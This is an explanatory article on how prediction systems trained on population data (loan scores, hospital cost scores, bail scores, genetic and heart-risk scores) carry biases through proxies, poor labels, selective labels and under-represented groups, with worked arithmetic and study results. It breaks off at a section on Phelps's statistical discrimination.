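# How prediction systems trained on whole populations spread the biases in their data

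## What does it mean to predict people from population data?

A population-trained predictor is a model that learns patterns from the records of many people and uses them to score individuals or describe groups. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, employers to sort job applications, and courts to judge whether a defendant can safely await trial at home. The model has only a few recorded facts about each new person. Its output is an estimate of how things turned out for earlier people with similar facts.

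Current concerns about these models took shape in the mid-2010s. Supporters of data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, had argued that it removes human prejudice from decisions. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), Barocas and Selbst replied that an algorithm is only as good as its data. Records can carry the prejudices of past decision-makers or the wider biases of a society, so an apparent discovery may be an old pattern of exclusion. They thought the resulting discrimination was almost always unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and hard to explain to a court. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil discussed the draft in a post on her blog mathbabe, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), and concluded that US law was not equipped for the problem. In her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*,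 she added that wide use turns harmful models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces" (quoted in Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

### One loan application from start to finish

Suppose a lender has files on 100,000 past personal loans. Each file lists what the lender knew when the borrower applied: income, existing debts, missed payments, years at the same address and postcode. These are called features. The file also records what happened after the loan was made.

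The lender wants to know who will repay, but no database records this directly, so someone has to choose a recorded event to stand for it. For example, a borrower might count as having defaulted if a payment is more than 90 days late within two years. The recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict is called the label, or target variable. The slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) describe defining it as interpretive work, because the data miner must turn a practical problem into a question about the value of one variable, and the right variable is often not obvious. Under the 90-day definition, a borrower who pays on day 95 after a hospital stay gets the same label as one who takes the money and never repays. The lender also has labels only for people it has lent to, because applicants its staff turned down have no repayment history with it.

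Even if the lender deletes race from the files, the remaining features may include a proxy for it, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Postcode may help predict repayment because it reflects local job losses, but in a segregated city it also indicates race. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, discusses this problem as "redundant encodings". Accurate prediction often requires factors that correlate with legally protected traits, and he sees no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or how relevant a factor must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

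Training comes next. Software estimates a probability of default for each past loan, compares the estimate with the label, and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the error. In symbols, with n past borrowers, features xᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for default, 0 for repayment), training searches for the function f that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves further from the actual outcome. The average covers everybody, so small improvements for most people can outweigh large errors for a small group. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 borrowers are recent immigrants. An adjustment that adds 10 units of error for each of them and removes 1 unit for each of the other 97,000 lowers the average by 0.67 units (0.97 gained, 0.30 lost). Training therefore favours the adjustment, even if nobody at the lender has thought about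 immigrants.

The finished model gives each new applicant a score, for instance a 7% chance of default, and the lender chooses a threshold above which it refuses the loan. If the lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, it breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies 1,000 × (1 − p) = 9,000 × p, so it sets the threshold at 10%. It then approves an applicant at 9% and refuses one at 11%, though the difference between them may well be smaller than the model's margin of error. The threshold depends on the lender's costs and how much risk it will accept, so a different lender could use the same scores and refuse far fewer people. Each loan the lender does make then adds a record to the data for the next model.

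In excerpts on the blog Employment Assessment, Barocas and Selbst go through similar steps, from defining the target variable, through labelling and collecting the data, to selecting features. They point to places where an innocent choice can hurt a protected group.

Many other systems share this design and differ in what goes into it.

| System | Past records | Typical label | What depends on the output |
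|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Debts and payment histories | A seriously late payment | Approval and interest rate |
| Health risk score | Insurance claims, diagnoses | Future cost of care | A place in a care programme |
| Hiring screen | Past applicants and employees | An earlier hire or a good rating | Whether a recruiter reads the application |
| Bail score | Arrest and court files | A new arrest or missed hearing | Release or detention before trial |
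| Language model asked about a group | Text from very many writers | The next word in a passage | A description of what the group thinks |

Unlike the other systems, a language model has no threshold, and nobody chose its label with a social question in mind. But a researcher who asks one how rural voters feel about a tax still gets a prediction from population data. The answer is based on patterns in text by rural voters and, just as much, in text by others about them.

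### Two meanings of "homogenising"

Critics often complain that such models homogenise people. The word covers two separate effects.

Within one model, people with similar records get similar predictions. Two applicants with the same income, debts, postcode and payment history receive the same score, even if one has just been promoted and the other is about to lose her job. Some of this is unavoidable, because the model predicts what a person will do from what similar people have done. The effect is stronger for people whom the records describe poorly. Eight borrowers who all repaid may have been lucky, so statisticians commonly blend a small group's own rate with the rate for everyone. Suppose 10% of all borrowers default, and the lender gives that general rate the weight of 40 extra cases. For eight borrowers with foreign credit files and no defaults, the blended estimate is 4 ÷ 48, or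 8.3%, which is close to the general rate. For 1,000 such borrowers with no defaults, it would be 4 ÷ 1,040, or 0.4%, only because there are more records. Blending can also make a small group that repays badly look safer than it is.

Researchers use the term outcome homogenisation for cases where one person gets the same verdict from many decision-makers. One suspected cause is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan retell a case from O'Neil's book about Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) lists other names for closely related worries, including "algorithmic blackballing"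 and "systemic exclusion".

Either effect can occur without the other. A small lender with a crude model may treat very different borrowers alike, while those it refuses get a loan from another lender. A national score built on a thousand features could distinguish every applicant and still lead every bank to give a particular applicant the same answer. More detailed records would help borrowers whom a crude model confuses with others, but they may do little for someone whom every bank refuses because of the same highly detailed score.

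### Why scale matters

Suppose a prejudiced clerk at one bank wrongly refuses a fifth of the creditworthy applicants from some minority. The harm is limited because the clerk sees perhaps a few hundred people a year and an applicant can go to another bank. If a town has three banks, and the clerk at each wrongly refuses one in five such applicants independently of the others, the chance of being refused at all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the three banks instead buy the same score, with the same 20% error rate, and apply the same threshold, anyone refused by one is refused by all. The chance of being refused everywhere is then 20%, which is 25 times as high, even though no bank has become less accurate.

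This arithmetic assumes that the clerks' decisions were independent and that the banks will lend to everyone who qualifies. Clerks in one town may well share a prejudice, in which case the old figure was higher than 0.8%. The second assumption doesn't carry over to jobs, because the number of vacancies is more or less fixed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared hiring algorithm therefore changes which applicants are left without a job, but not how many.

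Jain and colleagues take useful terms for this comparison from the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin. A bottleneck is a decision point that controls access to later opportunities. It is more severe when it affects a wider range of people and opportunities (its pervasiveness) and when it is closer to an absolute bar than to a weak preference (its strictness). The clerk's refusal is strict but applies at only one counter. A score that every lender in the country uses as a cut-off is both strict and pervasive, though it becomes less severe if lenders treat it as one consideration among several.

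Scale can also help correct bias. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes trace back to a single ranking. A vendor can correct one model for all its customers at once, which would be impossible with ten thousand clerks making separate decisions.

### Counting errors

Whether a model treats groups differently depends on what you count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default if everyone got a loan. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is 10%. The model flags 150 applicants as too risky, of whom 60 would default and 90 would repay.

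Those 90 are false positives, because the model predicted an event that would not have occurred. The false positive rate is 10%, since 900 people would repay and the model flagged 90 of them. The 40 defaulters whom the model missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 40 out of 100 defaulters, or 40%. Most of the flagged applicants would have repaid, even though the model flags defaulters at six times the rate it flags good borrowers. This is normal when the base rate is low. "Positive" means that the model predicted the event, whether the event is good or bad. If a hiring model predicts success in the job, a capable person it rejects is a false negative. Lenders seldom see their false positives, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

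A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 200 applicants are scored at a 10% risk of default, about 20 should default, and the rate should be about 10% among both women and men.

Jain and colleagues set out the rival proposals for what a fair system should equalise. Supporters of demographic parity want equal acceptance rates across groups. Supporters of equalised odds want people with the same actual outcome to have the same chance of each decision, so that both error rates match across groups. Supporters of calibration want a score to mean the same thing for everyone. These demands can conflict. If more members of one group default in the records, using a calibrated score will still lead to more refusals for that group. Error rates and calibration are also measured against the recorded labels, so labels that misstate one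 group's outcomes will distort both.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a group produces markedly worse results for that group. In US employment law, it is also called adverse impact and is distinct from disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of their race or sex. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a screen passes 45% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67.

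For decades, US agencies compared that number with four-fifths, or 0.8. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, enforcement agencies generally regarded a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A ratio of 0.67 is below the threshold, and the women's rate would have to reach 36% to meet it. The threshold was always a rule of thumb. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it rested on small numbers. For example, selecting three of 10 women and nine of 20 men also gives 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.89. Agencies also looked first at the whole hiring process. If the final totals showed no adverse impact, they would not usually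 examine a single component, such as an automated screen.

An employer that failed the rule did not automatically lose its case. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes a three-part test. The worker first shows that a practice has a disparate effect. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact. Barocas and Selbst considered the second step the weak point. Data mining looks for features that predict later outcomes, so its results already supply much of the employer's defence, even where the correlation reflects past prejudice or faulty data. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, is more confident in the existing law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she argues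 that the long-standing question of whether a screen measures what the job requires applies just as well to a machine that scores résumés.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employment discrimination law may apply to selection tools that use AI. The four-fifths rule has since lost its legal standing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, struck them from its own regulations. The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December 2026 and adds that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title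 VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. Lenders have more freedom, because under a federal rule in effect since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The consumer finance regulator had not taken that position in the nearly 50 years before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The impact ratio is still useful, however a court treats it. It requires only counts of who applied and who was selected, so it does not depend on a label that may be wrong. But those counts cannot show whether the people turned away would have done the job well.

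## What happens when the training target is a poor stand-in?

Suppose two patients, Ann and Beth, both have diabetes and heart failure, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. Ann lives near a clinic and gets all of it. Beth has no car and loses pay whenever she leaves work, so she skips appointments and gets $6,000 of care. A model that predicts cost perfectly will output $10,000 for Ann and $6,000 for Beth. If a hospital offers extra nursing to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, Ann gets it and Beth doesn't. To qualify, someone with Beth's difficulties would have to need about $13,333 of care, two-thirds more than someone with Ann's access.

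More data would not help Beth, because the model already predicts cost without error. The problem is label bias, which is error that arises because the label differs from the outcome that matters, and differs more for some groups than others. If every patient got 60% of the care they needed, costs would understate need but still rank patients correctly. Random error is also less of a problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that if a label differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra information generally still improves predictions of the truth.

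A hospital can test for label bias if it has a separate measure of the outcome that matters. It takes patients with the same score and checks whether their average health differs by race. With R for the risk score and H for health, an unbiased score satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E[H | R, Black] is the average health of Black patients with score R. This is the calibration test again, with health in place of the label, and a score can pass it for cost while failing it for health. It does not require equal enrolment rates across groups, which some researchers argue can harm patients.

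### A cost score in one American hospital

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Outside researchers can seldom examine these tools, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the training target and the patients' later health records.

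The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs. The hospital automatically referred patients at or above the 97th percentile to the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th.

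At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The team calculated that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. The clinical measurements are a useful check because a count of diagnosed conditions may be too low for people who seldom see a doctor.

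The score was, however, well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. But cost understated Black patients' health needs, because they cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the team controlled for the specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices.

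The impact ratio would also have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the observations but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The ratio for White patients is therefore about 0.63, which under the four-fifths rule would have suggested that the score disadvantaged them. But the Black patients in the sample were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and the score reflected only part of that difference.

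To estimate how many Black patients the cut-off missed, the team compared the White patient just above it with the Black patient just below. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it came from a simulation, not a working model, and the simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital cannot know in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off never displaced anyone above it.

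### Training on other labels

The team got a more practical estimate by training three models on a random two-thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race. One label was avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
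|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the patients selected accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending. That is a drawback if the aim is to find the most expensive patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable. They add, though, that care-management programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and that these programmes increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost may therefore be the better label even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

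The hospital's doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the score, but they made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within what chance would produce. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

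Label bias can also make extra inputs harmful. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined this case with the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained one model on 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and another on only the 128 that described current health. Both predicted future cost. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending very well, so including it makes the model rank patients more by cost and less by illness.

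### What happened to the scores

The original study covered one product at one hospital. The product's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. After accounting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

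PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the seller as Optum, a health services company. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model was one of many data elements and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures give that defence little support, at least at this hospital. New York regulators sent Optum a letter telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to another report in the same database.

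The correction does not seem to have spread through the industry. In his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, but he gave no count. He also complained that many developers still market cost predictors as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs", and pointed out that the same fault affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who has trouble getting care.

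Other scores may behave differently. In 2020, Milliman tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models on Medicare data, using a similar definition of bias, and reported no sign of it. The result is plausible, but Milliman sells the models it tested.

### Testing a label before training

Obermeyer's team found the fault in a product that hospitals were already using. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called AEquity that a developer can run on a small sample before building the full model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. AEquity measures how quickly the reconstruction improves as the network trains on more patients from each group, and uses this to estimate how many examples each group needs. If Black and White patients with the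 same label need very different numbers, the label probably applies to different kinds of patient in the two groups.

A test of AEquity on the health-cost case used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, who made up 3% of the available data. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the gap between the groups was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the gap was not distinguishable from zero. This result supports using chronic conditions as the label, as the earlier experiments did. Among low-risk patients, some gap remained under every label, though it was smaller for chronic conditions than for either kind of cost.

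This test used a case with a known answer. A developer still has to think of the candidate labels and collect them. A small gap shows only that the patients behind a label look alike, so a label that was wrong in the same way for both groups could pass. Sometimes the method can only identify the least bad option. When Gulamali and colleagues applied it to deaths in a national health survey, the gap was 0.60 for death within five years and 1.00 for death within one year, and they chose the five-year label. They also acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint why a dataset is biased.

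### Arrests in place of offences

Criminal courts have a harder problem than hospitals, which can at least compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the defendant again. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for US courts, uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the score therefore absorbs social biases in who gets arrested. Developers can choose between arrests for any offence, which are plentiful, and arrests for violent offences, which are rarer but more meaningful.

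The argument for using violent arrests as a stand-in for offending is that police have less discretion over them. For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether violent arrests are more even-handed. They used police records from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016, limited to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The data included 9,181 killings, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies and more than three million assaults.

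Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, arrest rates were generally higher for White offenders. Most of this gap was geographic, because police forces with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may be because police put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or because communities with a history of over-policing are less willing to cooperate. The study could count only crimes that police knew about, and the direction of its regression results depended on which crimes it included.

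Arrest labels may exaggerate Black defendants' offending where police look for drugs and understate it where police leave assaults unsolved. Low arrest rates for a type of crime also hide risk. For example, Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores could severely underestimate reoffending by sex offenders.

Arrest labels can misrepresent places as well as people. Suppose police catch half of all offences in a heavily patrolled district and a quarter in a quiet one, and one person from each district was arrested four times last year. The person in the patrolled district probably committed about eight offences, and the person in the quiet district about 16. If the average for such people is eight in both districts, and each person moves halfway back to the average, the first will commit eight offences next year and the second 12. Police will arrest the first four times and the second three times.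 A model that uses district as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the patrolled district, who offends less often.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general rule for simple (linear) models. If, among people who are alike on the other inputs, a further input rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. They illustrated the rule with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offences because nobody has a record of all crime. Removing the arrest location improved predictions of offending if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest history, but worsened those predictions if people there offended sufficiently more. The arrest data alone cannot show which is true,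 so the developer has to rely on an outside theory of how police and offenders behave.

Testing a score on more arrest data only repeats the error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends placing more confidence in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failing to appear in court. Where police also use predictions to decide where to patrol, the resulting arrests can reinforce the bias in later predictions.

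### Outcomes that only some people get to have

Missing a court date is a cleaner label than arrest, but it can be observed only for defendants who were released before trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which people's outcomes are recorded, as with the lender that had repayment records only for its own borrowers. In medicine, a diagnosis may exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

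Such labels may be accurate for the people who have them, but a model trained on them can mislead when applied to everyone else. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model estimates how likely an outcome is for people the human decision-maker selected, rather than for people in general. For example, a loan officer may approve an applicant with poor credit because she seemed unusually reliable in the interview. If the file doesn't record that impression, the model learns from such cases that poor credit is safer than it is.

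Evaluation has the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that accuracy on the available records covers only the people who were selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a microlending company. He could check the model against repayment records when it rejected someone the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had refused, because that person had no repayment record.

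The resulting uncertainty can be large. A model might approve 600 applicants, of whom loan officers had approved 500 and refused 100. If 40 of the 500 defaulted, the default rate among all 600 could range from 6.7%, if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, to 23.3%, if none would have.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70, researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the model detain the 20 it rates as riskiest. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the stricter judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, and it provides no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

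D'Amour describes a newer approach by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use randomised trials in which some decision-makers receive AI advice and others don't. Random assignment means that both arms should contain the same proportion of people who would default if they got a loan. If decision-makers in one arm approve more of these people, they must refuse fewer of them. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in accuracy between the two arms without knowing whether the refused applicants would have defaulted. They can only set upper and lower limits for an AI system acting alone, though these are tighter than the earlier method allows.

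Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found that selective labels had a small effect on measurements of bias in one large system. They studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts had assigned roughly at random among 268 bail judges. They trained a model on the released defendants, without using race, and set it to recommend release at the city's actual rate of 73%. To fill in the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they looked at how misconduct among released defendants varied with a judge's leniency, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone.

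By this estimate, the model recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Ignoring the missing labels and using only the released defendants lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. But New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, and a lender or employer that rejects most applicants is missing a far larger share of outcomes. Misconduct in this study also included being arrested for a new crime, so even the corrected estimate depends on whom the police chose to arrest.

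## What happens to people the data describe badly?

A model can predict badly for some people even when its developer has chosen a good label. The training data may include too few people like them, so the model mostly learns other people's patterns. Or the data may include plenty of them, but with records so sparse or error-prone that good and bad risks look alike. These problems need different remedies, because recruiting more people from a group does little good if their records are just as uninformative.

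### When the majority sets the pattern

Suppose a hospital uses patients' visits to the doctor to predict how ill they will be next year. For 90% of patients, who can see a doctor easily, frequent visits are a sign of illness. The other 10% live far from any clinic, and those who manage frequent visits get treatment and end up healthier. Put visits and illness on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the sums simple, let illness equal visits in the majority and minus visits in the minority. The model predicts illness as w × visits, and training chooses the w that minimises the average squared error:

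0.9 × (w − 1)² + 0.1 × (w + 1)²

The answer is w = 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. If the hospital had ignored visits and predicted average illness for everyone, the error would have been 1 for both groups. The model therefore cuts the overall error from 1 to 0.36 but more than triples it for the minority.

Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would still give w = 0.8. Counting the two groups equally would move w to 0, which makes the model useless for everybody. The solution here is to let the model use a different w for each group, for example by giving it each patient's distance from a clinic. If visits meant the same thing in both groups, making up only a tenth of the data would not hurt the minority, provided there were enough patients overall to estimate w.

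In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in medical models. Warning signs found only in a small group may have so little influence on training that the model treats them as noise. The model can then score well overall while missing many of the sick people in that group.

### Genetic risk scores

Genetics offers an unusually well-measured example. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a trait or disease by adding up many small effects:

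score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

Each g is the number of copies of a genetic variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is that variant's estimated effect. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which search the DNA of large numbers of people for variants associated with the trait. About 79% of GWAS participants were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019, *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*).

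This imbalance harms prediction even if every variant has the same effect in everyone. A study has more power to detect a variant that many of its participants carry, so studies of Europeans find variants common in Europe and miss some that matter elsewhere. Studies also often detect a marker that people tend to inherit with the causal variant, rather than the causal variant itself. The strength of that link depends on a population's history, so a marker that predicts well in one population may predict poorly in another. Differences in environment can reduce accuracy further, in ways that are harder to predict.

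Martin and colleagues tested genetic scores built from European data on 17 physical and blood measurements in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Relative to Europeans, accuracy was 1.7 times lower in South Asians, 2.5 times lower in East Asians and 4.9 times lower in Africans. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) cites somewhat smaller losses from the same work, of about 37%, 50% and 78%. Martin's team also ran studies of equal size in Britain and Japan. In each country, scores built on local data predicted better, which suggests that the losses come from using scores in a different population from the one they were built on, and not simply from European genomes being easier to predict from.

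Predictions become gradually less accurate as people differ more from the training data. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, built scores that predict traits from DNA, using data from 371,018 people whom the UK Biobank labels white British. They then applied the scores to patients in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, the average correlation between a patient's genetic distance from the training group and the estimated accuracy of the score was −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Accuracy in that most distant tenth was about the same as in the closest tenth of Hispanic patients. A single accuracy figure for "Europeans" or "Hispanics" hides this variation.

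Ding's team calculated how uncertain each prediction should be, assuming that variants have the same effects in everyone. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far predictions were from the actual traits of 69,500 people in the UK Biobank. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual errors. For most of the 15 traits they studied, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more than genetic distance did, though still very little. Some traits didn't follow the usual trend. For white blood cell counts, accuracy across groups of people fell almost to zero at a short genetic distance from the training group.

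These findings are compatible because height depends on many things that no score captures. Most of the error in one person's prediction therefore has nothing to do with ancestry, even when the score works worse on average for people far from the training group. A health service can use genetic distance to judge whether a score suits a population, but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

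The imbalance in the data remains large. In *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024) reported that people of European descent made up 94.48% of participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) in September 2024. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (2026) gives 90.53% for mid-2025, but the difference may not reflect progress, because such totals can count the same person once for every study that uses their DNA. This method gave the United Kingdom 3,675.9 million participants in 2021, when its population was 67 million. Corpas and colleagues add that the number of genomes from other groups is growing, though repeated use of the same European data can hide this growth.

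A shortage of records also makes improvements hard to verify. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* (2026) presents new risk scores for a common heart-rhythm disorder. The new scores outperformed an earlier one in every ancestry group, but the test data contained 11,087 European-ancestry cases and only 90 South Asian ones, so the size of the benefit to South Asians is very uncertain.

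### Heart-risk equations away from home

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948, and doctors in many countries have used equations based on it to estimate a patient's chance of heart disease. Such an equation combines a baseline risk with weights for factors like age, smoking and blood pressure. If smoking is equally harmful in another country but heart disease is rarer there, the weight for smoking will still be right but the baseline will be too high. If the equation assumed a baseline of 10% and the true figure were 6%, it would overstate the typical patient's risk by two-thirds, and doctors might prescribe drugs to people who don't need them.

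The Framingham score predicted well for White populations of European descent but overestimated average risk in a more representative sample of British men, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a related score for type 2 diabetes that overestimated risk for White Americans and underestimated it for Black Americans. White participants were over-represented in that score's data, so a group can make up a large share of the records and still get inaccurate predictions. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when a score is checked on all groups together.

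SCORE2, a newer European equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, is meant to solve the baseline problem by adjusting its predictions to the average risk in each of four regions, but an average can still be wrong for groups within a region. Suppose 20% of a country's people are poor and have a 9% risk, while the rest have a 4% risk. An equation that matches the 5% average but ignores poverty will understate the risk of poor patients by almost half and overstate everyone else's by a quarter. In the Netherlands, SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. Chakradeo and colleagues report advice that doctors supplement it with their own judgement for these patients.

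British developers instead added the missing information to the equation. Zhao and colleagues recount that the calibration of Framingham-type tools had varied among White, South Asian and Black British patients. The later QRISK3 and QR4 equations include ethnicity and deprivation, and their developers checked calibration within groups. Zhao and colleagues warn that even these equations need fresh checks wherever patients or record-keeping differ from those in the original data.

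### The pull to the mean

A group can be well represented in the data and still have records that reveal little about its members. The economist Edmund Phelps analysed the consequences in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). He imagined an employer who knows each applicant's test result and group, and knows that tests are imperfect. Even without prejudice, such an employer may treat two applicants from different groups differently when their results are the same.

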